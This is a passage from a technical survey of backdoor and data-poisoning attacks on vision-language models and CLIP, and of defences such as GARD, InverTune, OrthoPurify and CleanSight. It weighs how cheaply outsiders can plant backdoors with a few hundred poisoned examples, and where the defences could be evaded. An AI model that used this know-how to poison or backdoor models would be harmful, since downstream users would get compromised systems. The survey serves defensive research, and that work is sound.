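To test whether people would notice the added code, the researchers asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to compare clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models. The backdoor made up 1% to 1.5% of each file. For the first 15 minutes, the participants didn't know that anything might be wrong, and nobody raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored version for Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred it for BLIP. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One person found it in the Qwen3-VL code, and nobody found it in the BLIP code.

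Fourteen people are too few to estimate a detection rate, and 20 minutes is not long to review four files of unfamiliar code. The participants did have an advantage over a real user because they received only the relevant files instead of a whole repository. But a real user may have a copy known to be official, which the participants apparently lacked. Automatically comparing the two copies would show the added lines. The user would still have to recognise them as malicious, unless any unexplained difference is reason enough to reject the model.

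The researchers also built a detector that monitors the model while it runs. It learns from clean inputs how much the model's internal state normally changes from one layer to the next, then flags unusual patterns. It caught all 500 triggered questions to Qwen3-VL, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. For BLIP, it caught 92.4% of triggered searches, with false alarms on 9.9% of clean ones. Because it detects the shift that the trigger causes, it cannot find a backdoor until someone triggers it.

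## How the cost compares with training from scratch

Some backdoors take seconds of computing, while others depend on tens of thousands of GPU-hours of training that the attacker often doesn't pay for. GPU-hours are only a rough guide because processors differ. CLIP was trained on Nvidia V100s, while much of the later work uses the faster A100. Counting one A100-hour as three V100-hours is reasonable for rough comparisons, but the true ratio depends on the model and the software.

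### Training CLIP from scratch

| Model | Processors and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, largest ResNet | 592 V100s × 18 days × 24 hours | 255,744 |
| Original CLIP, largest vision transformer | 256 V100s × 12 days × 24 hours | 73,728 |
| Small CLIP, 15 million pairs | stated as a total | about 600 |
| Small CLIP, 3 million pairs | 8 V100s × 12 hours (inferred) | about 96 |

The first two rows come from Radford and colleagues. They found that a version of the vision transformer performed best, although training the ResNet took 3.5 times as much compute. Both figures leave out the search for good training settings, which they did partly with short runs on a smaller model.

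The last two rows are the models that Carlini and Terzis trained for their poisoning experiments. The figure of 96 GPU-hours per model is inferred from the cost of their main backdoor experiment, which trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates. They write that cost as 3 × 32 × 12, or about 10,000 GPU-hours, but the product is only 1,152. The 12 is presumably the number of hours each run took on eight GPUs, which would make the total 9,216 GPU-hours, or 96 per model. This agrees with their separate statement that a model took roughly 100 GPU-hours.

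The original vision transformer cost about 770 times as much as one of these small models, mostly because it was trained on more data. It processed 12.8 billion pairs (32 passes through 400 million), while a small model processes 90 million (30 passes through 3 million). It also needed about five times as much computation per pair. However, a small CLIP can't replace the original because it is much less accurate. Models that Huang and colleagues trained on the same small collection classified about 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.2% for the original.

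Training methods that use less compute have narrowed the gap. Li, Wang and Xie (2023) found in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* that larger encoders can learn from shorter inputs, with fewer image patches and fewer words per caption. On eight A100s, their models reached 63.2% accuracy on ImageNet in about two days and 69.3% in about four. These runs took about 384 to 768 A100-hours, or roughly 1,150 to 2,300 V100-hours, and produced models 7 to 13 percentage points less accurate than the original CLIP.

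Recent experiments with small encoders also use far less compute than the original CLIP. *LAION-BVD* (2026), which introduces a video training dataset, lists 2,187 A100-hours for CLIP training, apparently the total for all of its CLIP runs, of which there were at least ten. The longest runs processed 307 million pairs, or 2.4% of the original's 12.8 billion.

A text-generating VLM takes more computing to train from scratch because it also contains a language model. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is the original CLIP vision transformer after one extra pass through the data at a higher resolution. LLaVA-1.5 therefore required at least 74,000 V100-hours, not counting the pre-training of its 7-billion-weight language model. Anyone who downloads the finished model avoids having to repeat this training.

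### Fine-tuning

Most of the compute used to fine-tune a backdoor into a VLM is what ordinary fine-tuning would need anyway. *BiVLC* (2024), a benchmark on matching pictures with captions, reports times for fine-tuning CLIP without any attack. On one A100, this took about 18 hours on each of two smaller datasets and about six days on the largest. Counting each A100-hour as three V100-hours, that is 54 and 432 V100-hours, compared with 73,728 for pre-training the largest CLIP vision transformer. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore used between 1/1,400 and 1/170 as much compute, though part of this gap may come from a difference in encoder size.

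Attack papers are less precise about their costs:

| Training run | Published information | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision, CLIP encoder | 8 hours, processor not named | 8 if it used one processor |
| IAG, LLaVA-1.5 | about 2,000 steps of 20.08 seconds on A6000s | 11.2 × number of processors |
| IAG, InternVL-2.5 | about 2,000 steps of 19.13 seconds on A6000s | 10.6 × number of processors |
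| *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA-1.5 | about 316 steps, no hardware or time | estimated 1.6 × number of processors |

None of the three papers gives the type of processor, the number and the time together, and *BackdoorVLM* gives none of them. One can still estimate the cost of its runs from the number of training steps. For about 20,200 examples, two passes and 128 examples per step, the number is:

20,200 × 2 / 128 ≈ 316 steps

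For *IAG*, Li and colleagues trained the same LLaVA model as *BackdoorVLM*, with the same number of examples per step. A step without the attack took 17.79 seconds, so 316 steps would take about 1.6 hours. This estimate could be off by a factor of several because IAG uses LoRA, while *BackdoorVLM*'s main runs train every weight in the language model and the projector, which takes more computing and much more memory.

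The unknown number of processors matters more. With eight, the *BackdoorVLM* run would take about 13 GPU-hours and the IAG run on LLaVA-1.5 about 89. IAG needed 22.3 gigabytes of memory for LLaVA-1.5, which fits on one A6000, but 128 examples in 20 seconds is fast for a single A6000, so there were probably several. Even 89 GPU-hours is only 0.12% of the 73,728 GPU-hours used to train CLIP's largest vision transformer. If an A6000 also did the work of three V100s, the share would be about 0.4%. The missing hardware details leave the compute needed for an attack very uncertain, but fine-tuning still takes well under 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

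Adding the IAG backdoor to fine-tuning increased the time per step from 17.79 to 20.08 seconds (13%) for LLaVA-1.5 and from 18.45 to 19.13 seconds (4%) for InternVL-2.5. The increase includes training the second network that produces IAG's triggers. Someone who already planned to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 would need about 1.3 extra hours to plant this backdoor.

Counting examples avoids the hardware problem. BadEncoder, for instance, went through 50,000 pictures 200 times to plant its backdoor in CLIP, for a total of 10 million. That is about 1/1,300 of the 12.8 billion pairs processed in CLIP's pre-training. The comparison isn't exact, because BadEncoder runs both an altered and an unaltered copy of the encoder and processes each picture with and without the trigger. The ratio is still similar to the one from GPU-hours.

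### EDT's timing table

Guo and colleagues, who proposed the lookup-table attack EDT, compared how long five attacks took on a vision transformer that classifies images. The table gives each attack's training time in hours.

| Dataset | From scratch | Fine-tuning | Reprogramming | TrojanNet | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 5.91 | 2.38 | 2.58 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 15.60 | 10.90 | 1.98 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
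| ImageNet | not run | 19.47 | 12.91 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The paper names no processor, so these are hours rather than GPU-hours.

Here, "from scratch" means training a model with random initial weights directly on the small task dataset, such as the 50,000 photos in CIFAR-10, without first pre-training it on a large general collection. The fine-tuning runs started from a model already pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Without pre-training, the CIFAR-10 model reached 66.9% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 98.5% for the fine-tuned model.

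Fine-tuning a large pre-trained model saves more than 99% of the cost of training it from scratch. The saving is less than a third for CIFAR-10, where training from scratch took 15.60 hours and fine-tuning took 10.90.

The hours are also not the minimum each attack needs. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training pictures as CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning on it took only 1.8 times as long, so the runs must have differed in something else, probably the number of passes through the data. Guo and colleagues timed each attack until it reached the success rate in their main results, and those rates differ widely. Reprogramming, which keeps the model fixed and trains only a new output layer, took 12.91 hours on ImageNet to reach a success rate of 3.95%.

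TrojanNet took 0.69 hours, or about 41 minutes, on every dataset, because it trains a separate small network to recognise the trigger.

EDT's figure of 0.00 covers only training. It excludes choosing a trigger, preparing the entries in the lookup table, writing the code for it, and testing the result. These steps should take seconds or minutes of computing, but the programming could take a person longer than setting up a standard fine-tuning run, at least the first time.

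Other edits also shift the work from training to preparation. BadEdit alters a language model within minutes, but somebody first had to develop the formula and find the right layers. In *TrojanMaxxing*, AI agents did the design work for less than $30 per attack. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $30 would rent 15 GPU-hours, enough for a small fine-tuning run. So when an attacker has to design an edit for each new model, editing may be no cheaper than fine-tuning.

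### What the attacker pays and what others pay

| Attacker's access | Attacker's computing | Paid for by others |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | almost none for a simple patch | the whole pre-training run |
| Fine-tuning data | from almost none to a few GPU-hours | pre-training and fine-tuning |
| The fine-tuning run | very roughly 10 to 100 GPU-hours | pre-training |
| The finished model | seconds to minutes, plus design and testing | pre-training |

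An experiment's total compute includes both the attacker's work and the victim's training, so it can make an attack look much more demanding than it is. Carlini and Terzis used roughly 10,000 GPU-hours to measure success rates over 96 models. A real attacker would put a checkerboard on 300 photos, which takes seconds on any laptop, and pay to get the photos into a dataset. The victim would use about 100 GPU-hours to train a small model on that dataset, or tens of thousands for a model like the original CLIP.

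This victim would have paid for the training anyway. In *BackdoorVLM*'s main setting, the 200 poisoned examples account for about 3 of the 316 training steps, so the victim would not be able to detect the attack from the bill.

Outsiders who want more than a simple patch may have to do some computing. To design the patch for VL-Trojan, *BackdoorVLM* went through 500 pictures 40 times, or 20,000 passes through an image encoder. For Shadowcast, it adjusted each of 200 pictures 1,000 times, which takes about 200,000 passes. That is about five times the 40,400 examples in the victim's training run, but each pass takes much less compute because it doesn't involve the language model. In Shadowcast's own experiments, adjusting 50 pictures took about 1.2 GPU-hours.

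Outsiders also have to decide whether to test the attack first. Someone who supplies fine-tuning data for a known public model can reproduce the victim's likely training run in perhaps 2 to 13 GPU-hours, judging by the estimate for *BackdoorVLM*. For someone who supplies pre-training data, a test on a small CLIP takes about 100 GPU-hours. Results vary between runs, so a single test isn't very informative. Training 32 models, as Carlini and Terzis did for each poisoning rate, would take about 3,100 GPU-hours. Few attackers could afford a test at the scale of the original CLIP, so most would have to place their pictures without knowing whether the attack would work at that scale.

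Published times usually cover only the final run, but an attacker who runs the fine-tuning also spends GPU time on failed attempts. Even ten attempts at 89 GPU-hours each would take about 900 GPU-hours, or 1.2% of the time used to pre-train CLIP's largest vision transformer.

### Do larger models need more poisoned examples?

Guo and colleagues argue that backdoor attacks become harder as models grow, which would mean that current results on small models overstate the danger to larger ones. They counted how many poisoned pictures the BadNets attack needed to succeed more than 90% of the time, and found that both this number and the training time rose with model size. They conclude that traditional backdoor attacks are not feasible for large pre-trained models, which is part of their case for EDT.

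An attacker who runs the training almost certainly needs more time for a larger model, because each training step takes more computation, even if the number of poisoned examples stays the same. For an outsider who only supplies data, the effort depends on the number of poisoned examples.

The largest study of that number suggests the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. A backdoored model should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

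They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the resulting 24 combinations, 72 in total. They measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The necessary share was therefore about 22 times smaller for the largest model, though the number of documents was the same.

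In the main experiment, larger models were also trained on more text. The extra clean text might weaken a backdoor while the larger model learns it from fewer examples, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the text help to separate them, as does a fine-tuning experiment. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of harmless data. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

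Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives outsiders more places to insert the same number of documents. This conclusion holds only if developers collect the extra text from sources that outsiders can change.

### Why the two results may differ

In their timing comparison, Guo and colleagues use "BadNets" to mean training from scratch. If they also trained from scratch in their test of model size, the larger models may have had too little data. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 alone classified only two thirds of clean pictures correctly, so it learned the ordinary task badly and may also have been slow to learn the trigger. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by giving larger models more text. Guo and colleagues' result may therefore apply to large models trained on too little data, which is not how developers build them.

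The triggers also differ. Language models easily learn to respond to a rare phrase, while an image model has to pick out a small patch from the rest of the picture. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 examples were enough for a made-up word, but a patch needed about 1,000 to produce refusals reliably. The number needed may stay nearly constant across model sizes for both kinds of trigger, with patches needing more, or it may rise with model size for patches alone. *BackdoorVLM* can't settle this because both models it tested have 7 billion weights.

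The evidence from CLIP is closer to Souly and colleagues' result. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, planted with 300 poisoned images, hardly weakened as the dataset grew, and larger models learned it more reliably. But their largest encoder had only about 30 million weights, compared with more than 86 million in the vision transformer Guo and colleagues used. For VL-Trojan, too, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share of the dataset.

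These results don't support the conclusion that conventional attacks are infeasible for large models. With a text trigger, 200 examples were enough to plant a backdoor in VLMs with 7 billion weights, about 80 times as many weights as that vision transformer has. Most attackers also don't need to train a large model from scratch, because they can start with a pre-trained one.

The number 250 should not be applied to VLMs, because the language models apparently saw each poisoned document only once. CLIP training repeats its data, so 300 pictures over 30 passes make 9,000 exposures to the trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, 200 examples over two passes make 400. How the exposures are spread across training steps may matter too. Souly and colleagues found that putting many poisoned examples in the same step made each one less effective, and they suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate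 steps to learn the backdoor.

In a dataset of 400 million pairs, the poisoned pairs could instead be spread too thinly. Processing 12.8 billion pairs, or 32 passes through the dataset, in batches of 32,768 takes about 390,000 steps. If 300 pairs in the dataset were poisoned, a poisoned pair would appear in only about one step in 41, alongside more than 32,000 clean pairs. In Carlini and Terzis's runs, with batches of 1,024, one appeared in about one step in ten. The language-model results suggest that this is not a serious obstacle, but they may not carry over to contrastive training, which compares each pair with the rest of its batch.

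### Testing this on VLMs

A direct test for text-generating VLMs would fine-tune several sizes of one model family on the same clean data and vary the number of poisoned examples with an image trigger. Four sizes and five poisoning levels, with three repeats of each combination, make 60 runs. At 2 to 13 GPU-hours each, the runs would take about 100 to 800 GPU-hours in total, or more if the family included models much larger than 7 billion weights. An ordinary university group could afford both this series and a second one that keeps the model fixed and varies the amount of clean data, as Souly and colleagues did.

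The important missing test for CLIP-type encoders is whether a few hundred poisoned pictures still work among hundreds of millions. Eight runs would take about 590,000 V100-hours with the original training compute, or about 3,100 to 6,100 A100-hours with the shorter training inputs used by Li, Wang and Xie. The low end is less than Carlini and Terzis's main experiment took, ignoring the difference in processors. But shortening the inputs means dropping or shrinking parts of the picture, so a small patch might not survive. The experimenters would have to check this on a small dataset first.

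## Whether backdoors last, and whether they can be found and removed

Many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before using it. If the data are clean, no example contains the backdoor's trigger, so the model's response to the trigger has no effect on the loss. That response changes only if training happens to alter the weights that produce it.

### What clean fine-tuning removes

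In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP. They planted six backdoors in a version with a small vision transformer, then trained each altered model for ten passes through clean data. One set of runs used 500,000 captioned web pictures, and the other used 20,000 ImageNet pictures with captions that named only the class. The table gives the backdoors' success rates in percent.

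| Backdoor | Before | After 500,000 web pairs | After 20,000 ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9 | 44.1 | 99.7 |
| Pattern blended into the whole picture | 99.9 | 75.7 | 90.1 |
| Wave pattern | 99.6 | 22.8 | 93.2 |
| BadEncoder | 99.4 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 99.9 | 89.6 | 99.9 |
| BadVision | 99.6 | 38.1 | 82.9 |

BadEncoder almost disappeared, while BadCLIP, which was designed to survive cleaning, hardly weakened. Longer runs removed more of every backdoor, but they used 25 times as many examples and more varied captions, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered. The longer runs also lowered average accuracy on clean pictures from 60.9% to 56.6%.

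The exact rates may not mean much. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, ran nearly the same test as Wang and colleagues on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, with the same number of web pairs and the same learning rate. The blended pattern still worked 64% of the time afterwards, compared with 0.2% in Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 test. BadCLIP survived at similar rates in both tests, 86% and 90%.

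For text-generating VLMs, the best evidence comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They planted six backdoors in the projector of LLaVA-1.5 and in the corresponding part of Qwen3-VL, then fine-tuned the same part with two passes over 1,000 clean examples. Attack success rates were between 82% and 100% before this fine-tuning, and the table shows the rates afterward, in percent.

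| Backdoor | LLaVA-1.5, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98.4 | 99.2 | 59.0 | 7.2 |
| Picture blended into the whole photo | 93.2 | 98.1 | 19.3 | 0.2 |
| Slight warping | 96.3 | 87.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Invisible coded message | 83.6 | 94.3 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| TrojVLM | 96.1 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| VLOOD | 28.3 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 |

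In the last column, training removed the backdoor in five of the six cases but damaged the model, and Qwen3-VL's score on ordinary questions fell from about 84 to between 9 and 65. In the sixth case, VLOOD, the score held at 86, but the backdoor remained. The warping-trigger backdoor on captions was removed without damaging the model, and the clean score stayed at 68.

A user with far more than 1,000 examples might remove more. Still, nobody should rely on ordinary fine-tuning to clean a suspect model.

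### Cleaning a CLIP-type encoder

CleanCLIP, from 2023, was the first well-known method for removing backdoors from CLIP. It fine-tunes on clean pairs in the usual way but adds a self-supervised loss, which trains the image encoder on pictures alone and the text encoder on captions alone, to weaken false links between the two. The training data still contains nothing that resembles a trigger.

InverTune tries to reconstruct the trigger first. It works in three steps:

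1. Find the target. The defender searches for one perturbation that makes the encoder misclassify pictures in general, then counts how often the encoder picks each class with and without it. A backdoor gives the search an easy route to the attacker's target, so the class with the largest increase is the suspect.
2. Rebuild a trigger. The defender searches for a pattern, and a mask that controls where it appears, that together push pictures towards the suspected class while changing them as little as possible.
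3. Retrain the neurons that respond. The defender compares the encoder's internal signals with and without the rebuilt trigger, picks out the neurons that react most, and trains only those to behave the same in both cases.

When BadCLIP targeted "mushroom", the first step raised the number of pictures classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. For BadEncoder, the number rose only from 422 to 2,522, but mushroom still came first.

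The rebuilt trigger only has to activate the same neurons as the real one, even if it looks different. Retraining with the first step's perturbation, without the second step, left BadCLIP working 54% of the time, compared with 0.5% after the full method.

InverTune needs 50,000 clean pictures and about two hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Over all six attacks on ImageNet, it reduced the success rate by an average of 89.9 percentage points, to 0.3%, and accuracy by 2.6 points. Its abstract reports an average reduction in success rate of 97.87% and an accuracy loss of 3.07%, but these figures match the results for a single attack, BadCLIP on ImageNet.

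The method depends on naming the backdoor's target class, or one close to it. When Sun and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor targeting "mushroom" but named the wrong class, the model still classified 1% of triggered pictures as mushrooms if they had named "agaric", a closely related class, and 79% if they had named "bee".

Wang and colleagues found that InverTune can fail to remove a backdoor when it identifies the wrong target class. InverTune searches for the target with a visible patch, but BadVision's trigger is faint noise over the whole picture. The search returned "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and the backdoor still worked 56% of the time after InverTune was applied. In a controlled test using BadCLIP with a whole-picture trigger, InverTune again chose the wrong class, and the backdoor still worked 73% of the time. That rate was 3% when InverTune was given the correct class.

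GARD avoids the problem by not looking for a target at all. For each clean picture, it makes two altered copies. One has faint noise over the whole picture, and the other has a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre. A short search adjusts each alteration to push the picture's embedding as far as possible from where it started. Training then pulls both embeddings back, by minimising

loss = (usual contrastive loss) + 0.8 × [1 − similarity(noisy copy, original)] + 0.8 × [1 − similarity(patched copy, original)]

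The original's embedding is held fixed, so training can lower the last two terms only by moving the embeddings of the altered copies. The method repeats the search as the encoder changes.

This should work if a search for any large change tends to find the backdoor, and a preliminary test suggests it does. On an encoder with BadVision, the noise search raised the average probability of the attacker's target by 30.6 points, while the patch search raised it by 0.03. With BadCLIP, which uses a patch, the patch search raised it by 3.4 points and the noise search by 0.1. The 3.4-point increase is small, but it was the largest for any of the 1,000 classes, even though the real trigger was half as wide as the search's patch and in a different place.

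The next table compares the methods on the vision transformer, using Wang and colleagues' results. The first six rows give remaining success rates in percent.

| | CleanCLIP | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 31.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Blended pattern | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Wave pattern | 8.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| BadEncoder | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| BadVision | 18.4 | 55.7 | 0.6 |
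| Average clean accuracy (60.9% before) | 55.0% | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| Clean data | 500,000 pairs | 50,000 pictures | 20,000 pictures |
| Time on one RTX 4090 | 215 minutes | 93 minutes | 43 minutes |

GARD also reduced the success rate of all six attacks on a ResNet-50 to below 1%, though average accuracy on that model fell by 3.3 points. Success rates also fell below 1% for two backdoors trained to resist GARD, each in two versions.

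The accuracy figures make GARD look somewhat better than it is, because it trained on ImageNet pictures with class names as captions and was tested on the same classes. In the two cases where Wang and colleagues measured ordinary fine-tuning on these data, it raised accuracy to about 63%, while GARD ended at 60% to 61%. For image search, where they used web captions instead, GARD lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points on average and 7.7 in the worst case, and up to 2.6% of triggered searches still returned the target.

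InverTune did worse here than in tests by its designers, Sun and colleagues. It reduced BadCLIP to 4.7% in the table, compared with 0.2% in their tests on the same type of encoder. GARD's results so far come only from its designers, and others may find a similar gap when they test it.

### How clean the data must be

All these repairs assume that the defender's own data are clean. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by adding pictures with BadCLIP's trigger and the attacker's label to GARD's 20,000 pictures.

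| Poisoned pictures added | Success rate after GARD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 68.7% |
| 5 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 98.8% |

Two poisoned pictures among the defender's "clean" ones were enough to undo most of the repair. This is a severe test, because the two pictures had to contain the same trigger as the backdoor. That is unlikely in an independent dataset but quite possible if the defender takes the clean pictures from the same source as the poisoned ones.

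A few poisoned examples do less harm to a new model than to one that already has a backdoor, because the new model has no backdoor for them to reinforce. Filtering data before fine-tuning can therefore help a lot. The local-density scan described earlier filters pre-training data. For fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues cite *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) among the defences designed for VLMs.

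How good a filter must be depends on the attack. If a filter caught 80% of VL-Trojan's 116 poisoned examples, the remaining 23 would still be enough for a success rate above 80%. Simpler triggers leave the filter more room for error. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, poisoned LLaVA-1.5's training data at several rates. With 1% of the data poisoned, three image triggers worked 57% to 100% of the time, and with 0.1%, none worked. A filter that removed 90% of the poisoned examples in the 1% case would therefore have stopped all three.

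### Removing a backdoor from a text-generating VLM

Yang and colleagues' method, OrthoPurify, requires the original model's weights. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights to get ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. It then separates the part of ΔW that holds the backdoor from the part that holds useful learning.

The defense first uses singular value decomposition to find the ten input directions in which ΔW has the strongest effect. To find out which directions a clean fine-tuning run would have used, the defender fine-tunes the original model on 64 clean examples for eight steps. This is far too little training to produce a good model, but the main directions of change settle almost immediately.

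The method matches the two sets of directions as closely as it can and measures the angle that remains between each pair. Directions that both runs share have a small angle. With six attacks on LLaVA-1.5, most angles were below 30 degrees, but in each case at least one was above 70. OrthoPurify treats anything above 50 degrees as suspect and removes it:

repaired weights = suspect weights − ΔW D Dᵀ

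Each column of D is a suspect direction of length one. For example, suppose fine-tuning changed a small matrix by the amounts on the left of the table, and the suspect direction is (0, 1), meaning the second input number.

| | Change before repair: first input | Change before repair: second input | Change after repair: first input | Change after repair: second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
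| Second output | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Inputs along the suspect direction now have the same effect as in the original model, while the effect of the first input number, which stands for useful learning, is unchanged.

In the main tests, the success rate fell to 0% for all six attacks on both models, for captions and for questions. Each result comes from 512 pictures, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The choice of directions matters, because removing the same number of directions at random from the same ten left average success rates of 37% to 71% on LLaVA-1.5's captions.

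Scores on clean inputs mostly stayed the same or improved after removal. LLaVA-1.5's caption score, which TrojVLM had lowered, rose from 107.7 to 130.1. The largest loss was with VLOOD, where LLaVA-1.5's question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4. In the cases reported, the method did not harm models fine-tuned without a backdoor, so a user can apply it without first proving that a backdoor exists.

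The whole procedure took 46 seconds on one RTX 3090. Clean fine-tuning took 25 minutes on two of these cards and left the patch backdoor almost intact.

OrthoPurify also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned all of LLaVA-1.5, and it reduced BadVision, a backdoor in the encoder, from 96.9% to 6.8%. An attacker can train a backdoor to stay closer to the ordinary directions, but lowering the threshold to 20 degrees removed that version too. The main tests used only image triggers, which is an important gap because text triggers were more reliable in *BackdoorVLM*.

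An attacker can also plant the same backdoor again in a repaired model. Yang and colleagues retrained repaired models on new poisoned examples. For models repaired with either of two older methods, 50 examples were enough to bring back a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify.

### Screening inputs while the model runs

Other defences leave the backdoor in place and try to stop inputs that contain the trigger. Zhang and colleagues' CleanSight uses the language model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. A trigger in the picture tends to pull attention away from the question.

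CleanSight measures the ratio of attention on the picture to attention on the text in a few middle layers, where the model combines the two. If these ratios differ too much from those of clean inputs, it removes the parts of the picture that attract abnormal attention, and the model answers from the rest.

On LLaVA-1.5, with 1% to 50% of the training data poisoned, the defense caught at least 97% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of clean ones. It also reduced the success rate of three backdoors to 0% in Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 billion to 32 billion weights. Scores on clean questions usually fell by about a point or less, and by 2.6 points at most.

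The screening was less effective against TrojVLM, which inserts a phrase into an otherwise normal description. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, 11.7% of triggered inputs still produced the phrase. The screening also adds time to every question, and they estimate that OrthoPurify takes less total time after 68 questions.

CleanSight needs access to the model's internal signals. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that uses only the model's output. The model is given the question twice, once as written and once with every token replaced by a random one. A normal model should answer the random version differently and with less certainty, while a model responding to a trigger may repeat its fixed answer with the same confidence.

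The test therefore looks for phrases that appear in both answers, then compares the model's uncertainty. At each step, uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities p that the model assigns to possible next tokens:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of p × log p)

The entropy is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability, and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The test averages the entropy over each answer and flags the input if the two answers share a phrase and their averages are nearly equal. It needs no clean data, but it requires a second run of the model and the token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

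The design suits backdoors that always give the same answer, such as a refusal, but it should do worse when the answer depends on the question. For example, IAG's trigger makes the model point to the wrong object only when a user asks it to locate one, and scrambling the request removes that instruction.

### Phantasia's re-test of earlier attacks

*Phantasia* applied two older defences to VLM attacks whose designers had presented them as hard to notice. One, ONION, comes from research on text. It removes each word from a sentence in turn and measures how much the sentence's perplexity falls:

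score of a word = perplexity with the word − perplexity without it

If a caption has a perplexity of 120 and deleting "backdoor" lowers it to 45, the word's score is 75, a strong sign that it doesn't belong. The original method works less well on phrases, because deleting one word of "bad model with backdoor injection" still leaves an odd sentence. The adapted version keeps deleting high-scoring words until the scores look like those of a normal sentence. It reduced TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

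These results cast doubt on whether caption scores can show that an attack is hidden. TrojVLM's score excludes the inserted phrase that a filter would look for.

The other defence, STRIP, comes from image classification. It mixes the suspect picture with several clean ones. If the output hardly changes, something in the suspect picture is probably overriding the rest of the mixture. The version adapted for VLMs measures how much the perplexity of the answer varies across five mixtures. It separated nearly all the AnyDoor and Shadowcast attack pictures from clean ones. However, AnyDoor is an adversarial attack and Shadowcast has no trigger, so this is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

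There is therefore good evidence that researchers have overestimated how well VLM backdoors stay hidden when the attack inserts an odd, fixed phrase. This may not hold for BadToken, which changes "red" to "green" and leaves a normal sentence. *Phantasia* also proposes an attack whose wrong answers fit the picture and vary with it, which removes the signals that both filters rely on.

### Edited and restructured models

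These defence tests used only backdoors planted by training, so how the defences would handle an edited model mostly has to be inferred. The answer depends on the kind of edit.

A calculated change to a weight matrix is the most favourable case for OrthoPurify. The rank-one edit described earlier, ΔW = y tᵀ / ||t||², acts only along the trigger's direction, t. If the method marks that direction as suspect, the amount it subtracts is

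ΔW × (t tᵀ / ||t||²) = y tᵀ / ||t||² = ΔW

This is the entire edit. But if the attacker changed nothing else, the defender could get the same result by restoring the original file. The method is useful only when the edit is hidden in a fine-tuned model that somebody wants to keep. Even then, it may miss a weak edit, because it examines only the ten strongest directions in each matrix.

Backdoors in added components are harder to find and remove. GARD's search relies on small improvements, but EDT's lookup table does nothing until a patch nearly matches the trigger, so the search has none to follow. The search also puts its patch in the centre of the image, while EDT checks the corner. Further training might never change the table. CleanSight may fail too, because the rest of the model receives an ordinary photo of a cat and should process it normally.

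The hidden step that Briglia and colleagues added to the model's program is triggered by a word in the question. Replacing every token, as Rong and colleagues do, would normally remove that word, so the answer would change and the input would pass as clean. The direct evidence on edited models comes from the attack papers, in which Briglia and colleagues used a monitor and Dabholkar and colleagues had an AI agent inspect the weights.

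### Checking a file's origin and architecture

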